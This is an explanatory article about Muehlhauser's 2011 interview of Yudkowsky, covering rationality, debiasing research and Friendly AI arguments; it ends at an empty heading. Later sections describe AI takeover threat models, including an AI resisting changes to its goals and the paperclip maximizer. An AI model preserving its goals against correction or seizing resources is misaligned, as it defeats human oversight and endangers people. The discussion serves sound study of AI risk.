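# Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 podcast interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, "Becoming a Rationalist"

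## The podcast, its host and its guest in early 2011

"Becoming a Rationalist" is an hour-long interview from early February 2011 on Luke Muehlhauser's podcast Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot, which dealt mostly with God and morality. Muehlhauser, who ran an atheist blog, questioned Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about human reasoning and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They discussed how people can come to hold truer beliefs and what a machine far more intelligent than people would have to value to be good for them. The interview came during Muehlhauser's move from arguing about religion to working on the risks of AI. By November of that year he was running the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked.

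### Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot

Muehlhauser released the first episode on January 6, 2009. He billed the podcast as an "interfaith interview show" with experts from all worldviews and a focus on the divide between Christianity and atheism. Ubook, an audio platform, uses that description in its catalog entry for the podcast, *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot*. The entry also gives the dates and lengths of the first thirteen episodes. In the first episode, Muehlhauser described losing his faith, discussed God and physics with Robert Russell, the founder of the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences, and took a listener's question about what atheism is. Six days later he released a two-and-a-half-hour episode with Mike Licona, a Christian apologist (someone who defends the faith by argument), on whether Jesus rose from the dead. The guest on February 1 was Mark van Steenwyk,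 the leader of a nonviolent Christian community, who had mentored Muehlhauser during his last year as a believer.

The podcast's name was also chosen with such guests in mind. In February 2010 exapologist, a blogger on the philosophy of religion, told readers in *lukeprogs excellent podcast* (2010) that the show was required listening ("lukeprog" was Muehlhauser's name online). In a reply under the post, someone who appears to be Muehlhauser explains that the podcast was originally going to be called "Above Us Only Sky," a line from John Lennon's "Imagine," a song about imagining a world without heaven. He wanted a name that theists would find more welcoming. The "pale blue dot" in the podcast's name is the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase for the Earth as seen from the edge of the solar system.

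Even so, philosophers soon dominated the guest list. On October 11, 2009 Stephen Finlay discussed his paper on the error theory, the view that moral statements are claims about moral facts and are all false because no such facts exist. In December Graham Oppy discussed the state of philosophical atheism. On January 11, 2010 Richard Otte discussed Hume's argument against believing in miracles and the problem of evil, the question of why a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering. Scientists appeared too, including the physicist Taner Edis, who announced his episode on May 7, 2010. In *Commonsense Atheism interview* (2010), he described it as 45 minutes of his "rant" about intelligent design, physics and God.

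The episode lengths in the Ubook catalog suggest that Muehlhauser was curious about what makes things good or bad, and let conversations about it run long. Half of those first thirteen episodes ran 47 minutes or less. The longest was the one on the resurrection, and the next three longest, at between 74 and 90 minutes each, were all about the foundations of morality.

The podcast was homemade, and its sound was uneven. Internet Infidels, a group that publishes arguments against the supernatural, recommended it in *Conversations from the Pale Blue Dot* (2010) but warned of the sound and of "rookie mistakes" such as leaving the introductory music running under the talk. The group also rated the discussions deeper than those on most other podcasts and called the guest list impressive. The show eventually ran to about 90 episodes. The first thirteen took a little over a year, so Muehlhauser must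 have released episodes much faster after January 2010.

### The host

Muehlhauser grew up in small-town Minnesota, the son of a pastor and an enthusiastic evangelical himself. He studied counseling psychology at college but became disenchanted with it and left without a degree. Around that time he started reading about the historical Jesus, hoping to deepen his faith, but came away with doubts. Works of apologetics did not settle them, and the arguments of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume strengthened them. He dated his atheism to January 11, 2007, and wrote a few days later that he felt he had been "born again, again."

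He then moved to Los Angeles, where he set up computer networks for businesses about thirty-five hours a week, or fewer when he could manage it. His real work was Common Sense Atheism, the blog he launched in late 2008. He educated himself in public there by posting long book reviews, bibliographies of academic papers and plain-English versions of professional philosophers' work. Posts often drew more than a hundred comments. Many of the readers were graduate students or professors of philosophy, and William Lane Craig, probably the best-known Christian debater on the existence of God, used some of Muehlhauser's material in class. Muehlhauser regretted having dropped out, because without a degree he could not attend graduate school and become a professor. The podcast must have made up for some of that, since he could talk for an hour at a time with the people whose papers he was reading.

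His interest in how people reason came out of the same crisis. In *My Own Story*, a chapter of his later online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser recalls discovering that he could be strongly confident of things without evidence, and even of "total nonsense." To learn how a brain could go so wrong, he read about confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and notice whatever supports one's existing beliefs, and the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a thing's risks and benefits by how one feels about it. By his own account, he spent as much time on the bad reasoning of atheists as on that of believers. *Common Sense Atheism* (2011), a fellow blogger's appreciation posted four months after the Yudkowsky interview, praises him as rigorous and "incredibly even-handed," and mentions in passing the enormous amount of time he spent on Yudkowsky's writings.

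Both the atheism debates and Yudkowsky's circle already used Bayes's theorem, a rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In its simplest form, you multiply the odds you gave a claim beforehand by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that an event has prior odds of 1 to 1,000, and that a witness is fifty times likelier to report it if it happened than if it did not. The report raises the odds fiftyfold, to 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20, but the event is still improbable.

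The historian Richard Carrier, a frequent critic of Christian claims, was a guest on the podcast more than once, first to discuss Christianity and ancient science. Carrier (2010) also mentions an exchange with Muehlhauser on the blog about the Bayesian treatment of witness testimony. Their next recorded conversation came out on January 4, 2011, a month before Yudkowsky's. According to Carrier's *CSA Interview* (2011), they discussed historical method and the evidence for Jesus, and digressed to the use of Bayes's theorem in a Christian argument for the resurrection and in the debate over whether the laws of physics look fine-tuned for life. Regular listeners would therefore have recognized at least some of Yudkowsky's vocabulary.

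Morality was the other standing interest. Muehlhauser, an atheist who had been a devout Christian, needed a new account of right and wrong, and two of the first five episodes were with Alonzo Fyfe, a writer who had worked one out. Under Fyfe's theory, desire utilitarianism (later "desirism"), a desire is good if it tends to fulfill other desires and bad if it tends to thwart them. Critics kept asking for proof that the fulfillment of desires is what matters. Fyfe (2009) replied that no proof was necessary, because fulfillment has no value in itself under the theory, which would hold even if nobody cared about fulfillment. In the notes to the January 2009 episode, Muehlhauser wrote that Fyfe might have produced the first ethical theory with an account of objective moral value "that really exists," and the two later hosted a second podcast together, Morality in the Real World.

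Muehlhauser became less interested in religion as his new worldview settled. He was writing more about neuroscience, artificial intelligence and metaethics, the study of what words like "good" mean and whether there are moral facts. He recalls finding the website Less Wrong around the middle of 2010 through his reading on rationality.

### The guest

Yudkowsky had founded Less Wrong in 2009. He was thirty-one when the episode came out, having been born on September 11, 1979, according to the EA Forum's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He worked at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He had co-founded it in 2000, and by 2011 it was devoted to the safety of AI more intelligent than people.

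The institute was tiny. In an interview that MIRI published later in 2011, Muehlhauser said it had eight full-time staff, four of them research fellows, and that supporting them cost $368,000 a year. Two of the eight, including Muehlhauser, had joined only that September, so the staff may well have been smaller in February. A summer appeal had just raised $250,000, with no one person giving more than $25,000. The researchers wrote no AI software. Muehlhauser said that most of the open problems were in mathematics and philosophy, and that when programmers offered to help, the institute told them it needed mathematicians. One product of this approach was "Timeless Decision Theory," which the institute had published in late 2010 and which deals with how an ideal agent should choose among its options.

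Two ideas lay behind all this work. The first, the intelligence explosion, comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every such task, he argued, could design a still better one, and intelligence would rise rapidly beyond the human level. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make." The second, Friendly AI, is Yudkowsky's name for a powerful AI designed to have goals that make its actions good for humanity.

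Yudkowsky spent years writing about human error because, according to MIRI's interview, he wanted to create a community of people who could think clearly about difficult problems, including Friendly AI. He began by writing hundreds of articles on another blog, Overcoming Bias. Those articles became the first contents of Less Wrong, and readers call the main body of them the Sequences. Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences between 2006 and 2009, and they cover reasoning, science, ethics and AI. In these essays, "rationality" means forming accurate beliefs and choosing actions that achieve one's goals, whatever those goals may be. This differs from the everyday picture of a rational person as cold or unemotional.

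By early 2011 Less Wrong was a group blog where members other than Yudkowsky published articles and readers voted on them. In the same interview Muehlhauser called its community an indispensable source of people and money for the institute. But he conceded that an organization devoted to both advanced AI and human rationality confused outsiders, and the institute planned to hand its rationality training to a separate body. Someone new to Yudkowsky's work in February 2011 would have found both subjects together, spread over several years of long essays with no obvious place to begin.

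### The episode

Muehlhauser announced the interview on Less Wrong on February 6, 2011 (Universal Time; possibly still the evening of the 5th in California), under the title "Becoming a Rationalist." He recommended it as introductory material that members could point other people to, since many who will not read a long article online will listen to a podcast on the way to work. He apologized for the self-promotion but added that the episode "could hardly be more relevant to Less Wrong." It ran about an hour, a little longer than the typical early episode, and Muehlhauser posted a transcript with the audio, as he had for Carrier's in January.

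He did not intend the interview for the site's regulars, one of whom commented that most of the conversation was familiar to anyone who had read enough of Yudkowsky's articles. This suggests that Yudkowsky used the hour to restate ideas he had already published, as suits an introduction, so his essays are a reasonable guide to what he meant by his brief remarks in the interview.

This account relies on the passages of the conversation that Less Wrong members quoted. One is about an AI that cannot get bored. Another is the final exchange, in which Muehlhauser asked about the book Yudkowsky had long been talking about writing. Yudkowsky said that the first draft was nearly finished and that the book seemed to have split in two. A commenter singled out this answer as interesting.

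## Rationality as the ability to change one's mind

When Muehlhauser asked about the unfinished book, Yudkowsky said one of its two halves was titled *How to Actually Change Your Mind*. That half covered the biases that stop people from changing their minds, the "little mental skills" they invent to protect their beliefs, and the counter-skills needed to defeat those.

Yudkowsky expected listeners to think that difficulty changing one's mind was a small problem, so he gave the example of Nobel laureates. He said that people typically win the prize for changing their minds once, and that many of them later become notorious for being unable to do it again. By that standard, people who changed their minds routinely, perhaps once a week, would be extraordinary. He called this a "terrifying Utopian vision" that his book would certainly not bring about, but he hoped the book might at least remove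 some of the sand from "the gears of thought."

Yudkowsky gave the remark about laureates as an illustration, without data, and there are reasons to doubt that it holds generally. Some scientists win for an instrument or a measurement and may never have had to abandon a belief to do so. Laureates who cling to a bad theory in old age also make better stories than those who quietly drop one, so they may seem more common than they are.

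### Rationality and rationalization

Yudkowsky explained the thinking behind the book at more length in an interview that the mathematician John Baez published the same year. When Baez asked for the key principles of thinking better, Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick one, it would be the difference between rationality and rationalization.

Yudkowsky gives the example of two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Both boxes carry signs that are imperfect evidence of what is inside. An honest inquirer lists the signs, weighs them, and then writes on the bottom line that box A has, say, a 37 percent chance of holding the diamond. A salesman working for the owner of box A first writes on the bottom line that box A contains the diamond, then fills the lines above with every argument he can think of. His arguments may all be true, but they cannot make his conclusion any more likely to be right,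 because he would have written the same conclusion wherever the diamond was.

Changing one's mind matters so much in Yudkowsky's account because someone who has already settled on an answer can reason skillfully and sincerely for years without getting closer to the truth.

Baez also asked whether rationality has a simple core. Yudkowsky thought much of an ideal reasoner's rationality is simple: Bayes's theorem for revising beliefs, a rule that favors simpler hypotheses at the outset, and a formula for choosing the action with the best expected result. People are harder to help because their errors are far more complicated, and each kind needs its own fix. He planned to devote the whole middle of the book to such practical advice, for readers who did not want to multiply and divide.

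### How far a belief should move

The arithmetic of odds, used earlier for the witness's report, also shows how far off a person's confidence can be if they fail to change their mind. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of a belief, or odds of 9 to 1, and then finds evidence that is four times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 9 to 4, or 69 percent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength lowers them to 9 to 16, or 36 percent. The person should still hold the belief after the first piece, though less firmly, but should think it probably wrong after the second.

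Now suppose the same person explains away each piece of evidence separately. They dismiss the first as a fluke and the second as coming from a biased source. Each excuse sounds plausible to someone who is still 90 percent sure, so their confidence never drops, however much evidence there is.

Some excuses for discounting evidence are good. If the source really is unreliable, the evidence was never four times as likely under the rival view, and the odds should move less. If the second report merely repeats the first, it should hardly count. The mistake is to look for such excuses only when the evidence is unwelcome.

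Probability theory rules out that habit. *Update Yourself Incrementally* (Yudkowsky, 2007) says that every expectation of evidence comes with "an equal and opposite expectation of counterevidence." Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of a belief, and the unwelcome evidence has an 80 percent chance of appearing if the belief is false and a 20 percent chance if it is true. They should then expect the evidence with 26 percent probability. Their confidence should drop to 69 percent if it appears and rise to 97 percent if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these average exactly 90 percent. Anyone who would become more confident if the evidence didn't appear must therefore become less confident if it does.

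Yudkowsky thought that people often become more confident in a belief after hearing arguments against it. In his essay *One Argument Against An Army* (2007), citizens of the imaginary country Freedonia suspect neighboring Sylvania of directing meteors at their cities. They have three reasons: the meteors fell near the border, Sylvania's stock market behaved oddly beforehand, and its ambassador muttered about "heavenly vengeance." A skeptic points out that Sylvania does billions in trade with Freedonia every year. A believer recites the three reasons, decides that three reasons outweigh one, and keeps the belief. When another skeptic says that Sylvania has no space program, the believer recites the same three reasons again, feeling surer after each exchange.

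The mistake is to count the old evidence again at each objection. Suppose the three reasons originally moved the believer from even odds to 9 to 1, and each objection should divide the odds by four. A believer who also multiplies the odds by nine again at each objection will be 95 percent sure after the first and 98 percent sure after the second, when the right answer is still 36 percent.

In *We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think* (2007), Yudkowsky concluded that by the time people can guess what they will decide, they have usually decided, often within half a second of hearing the question. He relied on a result from the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, who asked 24 colleagues with competing job offers how likely they were to take each one. Their average confidence in their predictions was only 66 percent, but 23 of the 24 took the job they had predicted.

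Twenty-four people choosing jobs is a small sample for such a broad claim. A Less Wrong reader who followed up the citation found that Griffin and Tversky also cite a 1990 study with a different result. The 92 students in that study predicted what they would do later in the academic year. They were 79 percent confident on average and right 69 percent of the time, so they departed from their predictions more often than they expected. The reader suggested changing one word of Yudkowsky's title to say that people change their minds less often than they *should*. The case for the book depends only on that weaker claim.

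The idea that opinions form early has better support. Klein and O'Brien (2018), in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, reported seven studies in which people overestimated how much evidence they and others would weigh before reaching a judgment. But these studies concern forming an opinion, and giving one up may work differently.

### Whether the skill can be taught

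Yudkowsky has warned that lessons about bias can backfire. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), he recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99 percent confident, they are right only about 70 percent of the time. He hurriedly added that she should apply this to herself too, not just to people she disagreed with. She was delighted and said she would use it "all the time."

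Yudkowsky supports this worry with research by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who found that people with strong political views work harder at attacking contrary arguments than friendly ones, even when asked to be objective. Politically knowledgeable people were more prone to this because they had more counterarguments to draw on. Learning about biases gives people still more ways to dismiss arguments they dislike. Yudkowsky once told an acquaintance about clever people who argue themselves into error. When he next said something the acquaintance disliked, the acquaintance accused him of being one of those people, without pointing to any flaw in what he had said. Yudkowsky resolved never again to mention overconfidence to an audience without first explaining how people use such knowledge against their opponents.

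Training might still work if it changed what people do as well as which biases they can name. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Debiasing Decisions*, with funding from a US intelligence research agency. They recruited 278 people in Pittsburgh, of whom 243 completed the laboratory session. They randomly assigned each person to watch a half-hour video or play a detective game for about an hour. Both covered confirmation bias and two other biases and gave advice on avoiding them. The game also let players make biased decisions, and gave them practice problems and feedback on how biased they had been.

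Scores for confirmation bias fell in both groups. Psychologists often express such a change as an effect size, counting about 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The effect size for the game was 1.09 immediately afterward and 0.58 two months later, compared with 0.38 and 0.26 for the video. The players also improved on kinds of confirmation bias that the game had not covered.

The result most relevant to Yudkowsky's worry came from a separate test of whether people could recognize the biases and tell them apart. Right after training, the video group scored 69 out of 100 and the game group only 59, although the game group had become less biased. Labeling a bias and avoiding it were evidently different skills.

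The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. About a fifth of those who finished the laboratory session did not complete the follow-up. Participants also knew they were being tested, whereas in ordinary life people get no warning before a bias affects their judgment.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, dealt with that last problem by hiding the test. The business school HEC Paris offered its graduate students a session with the same game. The students also worked on a case in an ordinary class, some before their session and some after it, and nobody told them that the case was related to the game. They had to decide whether a racing team should race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures. The case was a disguised version of the decision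 to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and only students who compared two separate graphs would see that the cold made failure nearly certain.

Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2 percent chose to race, compared with 58.8 percent of the 182 trained students. The trained students were therefore about 19 percent less likely to make the worse choice. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the Association for Psychological Science website also gives 19 percent, but the article's text gives 29 percent, which doesn't match its own numbers. The students' written explanations suggest what had changed. Trained students didn't fill the page with arguments for racing, as the salesman does for his side. They gave fewer than untrained students, 1.45 on average compared with 2.07, but did not give significantly more arguments against racing.

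The weak point is that students picked their own sessions, so the keener or more careful ones may have trained earlier. The trained group did score slightly higher on a short test of reflective thinking. To check for this, the researchers compared only students who had played within three days before or after the case. The gap was wider there, at 48 percent against 73 percent, but the comparison covers just 94 people. Sellier and colleagues had not registered their analysis plan in advance. In PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* (2024), an article for general readers, they acknowledge that the finding rests on a single field experiment and that others need to repeat it.

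Even on a generous reading, most of the trained students still made the wrong choice. They also had no stake in the racing team, and neither experiment tested anything nearly as hard as giving up a religion or a theory that made one's name. Still, the two studies support a modest version of Yudkowsky's hope, namely that an hour or so of practice with feedback can make people somewhat less one-sided, perhaps for weeks.

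Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, doubted that this was the right skill to work on. On his blog, Raw Thought, he argued that ordinary people usually fail to get what they want because of something as plain as procrastination or fear, and rarely because of a bias from the psychology literature. His example was Yudkowsky, whom he considered one of the most impressive writers on bias, but whose nonprofit had struggled for years before Muehlhauser's appointment. The objection has force because Yudkowsky's own definition of rationality includes achieving one's goals.

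### What became of the book

Yudkowsky came to agree with part of this. In February 2015 he wrote a preface to *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the collection that finally included *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, and used much of it to list his mistakes. He wrote that the largest was not realizing that knowing the theory is not enough, and that the hard part of learning to think this way is practicing it. He also thought he had chosen grand, abstract examples that gave readers little to practice on, and had written too much about belief and too little about action. He said of the essays' effect on readers, "It didn't work reliably, but it worked sometimes."

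The collection was probably not the book that Yudkowsky had described to Muehlhauser. The plan he gave Baez was for a new work of 27 chapters, each 5,000 to 10,000 words long, or 135,000 to 270,000 words in total. The collection, released in 2015, was an electronic edition of his old blog posts, which Rob Bensinger had reordered and lightly edited. It contained hundreds of posts in six books, according to the release notice for *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The second book, *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, kept the title from the podcast.

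It became a separate printed volume in December 2018, priced at $8. MIRI explained in *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality: From AI to Zombies"* (2018) that it had revised the text with new readers in mind and worried less about staying faithful to the original posts. It cut all but one essay from a group on doublethink. The first book, *Map and Territory*, came out in print the same day, and MIRI promised the other four over the following months. In September 2026 MIRI's page for the *Rationality* series still described them as forthcoming.

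## Friendly AI and the example of an AI that cannot get bored

In another passage that Less Wrong members quoted from the episode, Yudkowsky described how a machine's goals could go wrong. He imagined an AI that had every human value except boredom and so would fill the universe with a single exciting moment, repeated over and over.

The example is part of a longer argument for Friendly AI. A machine that can improve its own design might become far more powerful than anything else on Earth. It would use that power to pursue whatever goals it had, and if those goals left out even one part of what people value, the outcome could be worthless. The quoted passage covers only the last step of this argument. Yudkowsky's essays and the interview with Baez are the best sources for the earlier steps.

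### Power and goals

Yudkowsky told Baez that the human brain is probably nowhere near the limit of possible intelligence. He thought a mind a million times faster was physically possible, because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. Such a mind would experience a year every 31 seconds, and all the time since ancient Greece in less than a day. He expected better software to matter even more, because evolution is unlikely to have found the best design for general intelligence on its first try.

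Whether Good's cycle of machines designing better machines becomes an explosion depends on how much further improvement each gain makes possible. If each unit of improvement lets an AI find another 0.8 units, the gains shrink each round, and an initial gain of one unit leads to a total of only five. If each unit leads to another 1.1, the gains grow each round until something outside the process stops them. Yudkowsky (2013) called this the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and treated it as open.

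Yudkowsky argued that an AI would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had, so intelligence alone would not lead it to abandon foolish ones. He compared this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what the pill would lead him to do. Similarly, an AI that wanted only paperclips, Yudkowsky's stock example, would keep that goal because it would expect fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them.

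Yudkowsky admitted to Baez that he couldn't turn this into a formal argument. The existing mathematics of rational choice didn't work for an agent that modified the part of itself that did the modifying. One obstacle was Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent proof system containing ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own proofs trustworthy. An AI that required such a proof before approving a successor could not approve even one that reasoned exactly as it did. Yudkowsky was working on this problem in 2011, because a Friendly AI would have to keep its good goals while rewriting itself a vast number of times.

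### What a missing value could do

In *Value is Fragile*, posted on January 29, 2009, Yudkowsky argued for the last step. He wrote that a future not shaped by goals that inherit human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth." He was happy to imagine a good future as a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could never understand. But he thought that even this would happen only if something powerful wanted it to, and that most possible goals don't include it.

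Yudkowsky thought that leaving out any one of several human values could be fatal, though not every omission would be. He imagined a mind that valued the feelings of discovery and love without caring whether they were about anything real. It could spend eternity feeling as if it had just met the perfect partner, even though no such partner existed. Another AI might value everything people do except conscious experience. It would make real discoveries, but no conscious being would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this second case was possible, since he was still confused about consciousness.

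Yudkowsky had written an essay about boredom, *In Praise of Boredom*, eleven days earlier. He pointed out that people don't get bored with breathing, or with the general activity of learning from what they see. They do get bored with playing the same level of a video game forever, even if a few pixels change color. They want a steady supply of activities that teach them something new.

Boredom presumably evolved because it made our ancestors explore, but people now want novelty even when it brings them nothing else, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control. Novelty changed from an instrumental value, a means to other things, into a terminal value, wanted for its own sake. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the same change in a machine.

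### The example in numbers

A machine without boredom would still have some reason to try new things. It would have to choose between trying new options to learn what they are worth and repeating the best one it had found, which computer scientists call the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

Suppose there are ten kinds of experience, and the AI samples each five times to find the best. That takes 50 moments. If it has 1,000 moments, it can spend the other 950 repeating its favorite. If it has a million, it can spend 99.995 percent of them that way. The share it spends exploring shrinks as its future gets longer.

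Suppose the first experience of a kind is worth 1 to people, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. A thousand repeats of one kind are then worth about 7.5 in total, while a hundred of each of the ten kinds are worth about 52. An AI without boredom counts every repeat at full value, so it values the thousand repeats at 1,000 and counts any time spent on its second-favorite kind as a loss. Making it better at exploring wouldn't help, since it explores only to find out what to repeat. If people want lasting variety, they have to put it in the AI's goal.

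By the same numbers, the future might be poor without being worthless. Counting the AI's 50 varied samples raises the human value of its 1,000 moments to about 28. The loss is far greater if there are more kinds of good experience. With 1,000 kinds available, one moment of each would be worth 1,000, compared with 7.5 for repeating a single kind. Yudkowsky's "almost nothing" therefore needs a further assumption, either that there are very many kinds of good experience or that repeats lose their worth much faster than assumed here.

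Some readers of the boredom essay doubted that people need so much novelty. One pointed to players who have enjoyed thousands of rounds of Mario Kart, and asked whether an AI should force something more complicated on them. Another replied that these players may notice small differences each time, and that playing with friends also adds variety.

### Would an efficient AI get bored anyway?

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on Less Wrong, thought the example was mistaken. He argued that any efficient agent has reason to stop doing something that is no longer worthwhile and look for something better, so it would get boredom as an instrumental value without anyone building it in. Human boredom seems to work partly this way. In experiments, people's boredom depended on how informative a task was and on what they thought they were missing by doing it, and they explored more when they were more bored.

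Yudkowsky replied that the mathematics of exploration yields nothing like human boredom. An efficient explorer leaves an option when it expects to gain more by looking elsewhere. Otherwise it stays, whether it has repeated the option twice or a trillion times. It may not need to try the alternatives if it can work out their value by thinking.

Nancy Lebovitz, another commenter, doubted that an AI could ever know it had found the best possible moment. This matters for the arithmetic, which depends on there being only ten kinds of experience and on five samples of each being enough. Suppose instead that each new trial has a one-in-a-million chance of finding something 1 percent better, and the AI has a billion moments left to enjoy it. One more trial would gain the equivalent of ten moments on average and use up at most one, so the AI should keep looking. With only a million moments left, a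 trial would gain just a hundredth of a moment on average, so the AI should stop.

Later in 2011, a commenter took this further in a Less Wrong thread about Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. The commenter argued that an AI could not quickly finish exploring and settle into repetition, because just learning how best to expand through the galaxy would require such large experiments that it would take a very long time.

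These are good reasons to think that a capable AI might explore for ages, but they don't show that it would want variety. It can stop searching before it is certain that it has found the best moment, once the likely improvement no longer justifies the resources needed to keep looking. The search could also be dull by human standards, with the AI scoring and throwing away billions of nearly identical moments. Yudkowsky's reply establishes that efficient search is different from a love of novelty, but not how much of the future would be left for repetition.

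### Who chooses the values?

If one forgotten value can spoil the future, it is dangerous to give an AI a list of values that programmers wrote by hand. Yudkowsky's alternative was to have the AI work out what humanity would want if people could think their values through, and act where those wishes agreed. He insisted on this approach in a 2008 blog debate with the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson, writing that the programmers should not build in their own ideals, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. The debate fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

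Hanson objected that Yudkowsky would still be choosing the process that chose the values, and that many people would see the attempt to put the world under its control as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who splits a pie fairly is not on the same moral level as someone who grabs it all, even though both are acting on their own values. This is a fair answer to the charge of selfishness, but a weaker one to people who object that they had no say in who divides the pie.

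### Hanson's objection to a sudden explosion

The boredom example is most worrying if one AI has the universe to itself. Among many competing AIs, one that settled too early for the best method it knew might lose to others that kept learning. Competition might preserve something like curiosity, though not necessarily the rest of what people value.

Hanson doubted that one AI could get so far ahead. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, later called him one of the best-informed critics of the idea. Hanson agreed that machines would eventually hold most of the world's intelligence, and that growth might then be very fast. But he thought it unlikely that a small team's AI could start out knowing almost nothing and within weeks outdo the rest of the world combined.

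Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make better tools, which would help make still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. But the tools didn't make the team spectacularly better at improving tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few big insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

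Yudkowsky thought the difference was how directly the improvements fed back into the improver. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers, but they still thought with the same brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the system that does its thinking. He also pointed out that humans have completely outstripped chimpanzees. Hanson attributed the human advantage to language and culture, which let people accumulate one another's discoveries, and didn't think it required a great leap in the design of the brain.

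They also argued about speed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, reproduces a definition in which Yudkowsky expected the rise to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades." Hanson objected that to take over the world, an AI would have to grow more than a hundred-billion-billionfold in about a week. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He imagined some years of development before the critical point, and wrote that even a two-year explosion would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but not unheard-of.

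Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person on June 29, 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, less than five months after the podcast. Hanson compared intelligence to the thousands of little things that make New York a good city. Yudkowsky thought it was more like a car, a machine whose design someone could get right. Before the debate, 45 people in the audience sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterward, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, and many more were undecided. Hanson joked about having "won," but noted that contrarians usually win such debates.

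Hanson had also told the audience that there was a chance Yudkowsky was right, and that someone should be working on the problem. So they disagreed about how likely a local explosion was and how much attention it deserved compared with other upheavals. Even a small chance could justify the work of an institute with eight employees, but it would be a weaker reason to plan mainly for a sudden explosion.

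### The argument since 2011

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its conclusion. Yudkowsky had once worried that programmers would leave something out of an AI's goals. Companies now train a system until it behaves well instead of writing its goals, and the book claims that nobody can predict what goals such a system will have once it is powerful. The book's example is human evolution, which favored people who sought out energy-rich food, yet people invented sucralose, which is sweet but gives them no energy. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI with no concern for people would tend to kill them as a side effect of using the world's resources for something else.

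Hanson read the book on the day it came out and responded with *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). He thought the argument proved too much, because human descendants will also change in ways that nobody can predict, and by the same reasoning they would end up joyless and kill anyone weaker. He also doubted that training tells us nothing about what an AI will want, and that people get only one early chance to influence it. He thought they might have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward what they like. One reader compared AI to a car engine. Random changes to the blueprint will ruin the engine, but changes by people who understand it may not, so the danger lies in letting values drift without anyone guiding them. This answers the first objection, but not whether there will be time to correct mistakes. That depends on how suddenly AI rises, the question Hanson and Yudkowsky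 had failed to settle in 2011.

MIRI has stopped trying to build a Friendly AI. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, because it thought researchers were very unlikely to learn how to make advanced AI safe in time. It now argues for an international halt to the development of more powerful systems and studies how governments could enforce one.

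AI has begun to speed up AI research, though so far at large companies with enormous computing budgets rather than among individuals working at home. In September 2026 OpenAI described how it was using AI to accelerate its own work. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist warned at the same time of growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

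As long as people still do much of the research, their pace limits the feedback that Good and Yudkowsky described. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast. This limit weakens as AI's share grows, and if AI did 95 percent of the work, research would go twenty times as fast.

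## How Muehlhauser moved from atheism to AI risk

Good's argument about machines that design better machines also drew Muehlhauser into AI risk. In *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, originally titled *Facing the Singularity*, he writes that he first came across Good's paragraph on Less Wrong. It "ran me over like a train," he says, because it followed from things he already believed but had never put together.

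Muehlhauser spent a week looking for counterarguments, then accepted that an intelligence explosion was likely as long as science kept advancing. He readily accepted that the resulting machine would probably have the wrong goals. He had not yet read Yudkowsky on this, but he knew the work of Joshua Greene, a psychologist who studies moral judgment, and of Hume, who argued that people cannot work out what to want by reason alone.

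By his account, he immediately put his other projects on hold and spent a month reading almost everything Yudkowsky had written, along with articles by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He began writing for Less Wrong, won a place as a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, quit his job in Los Angeles and moved to Berkeley.

### Checking the story against the dates

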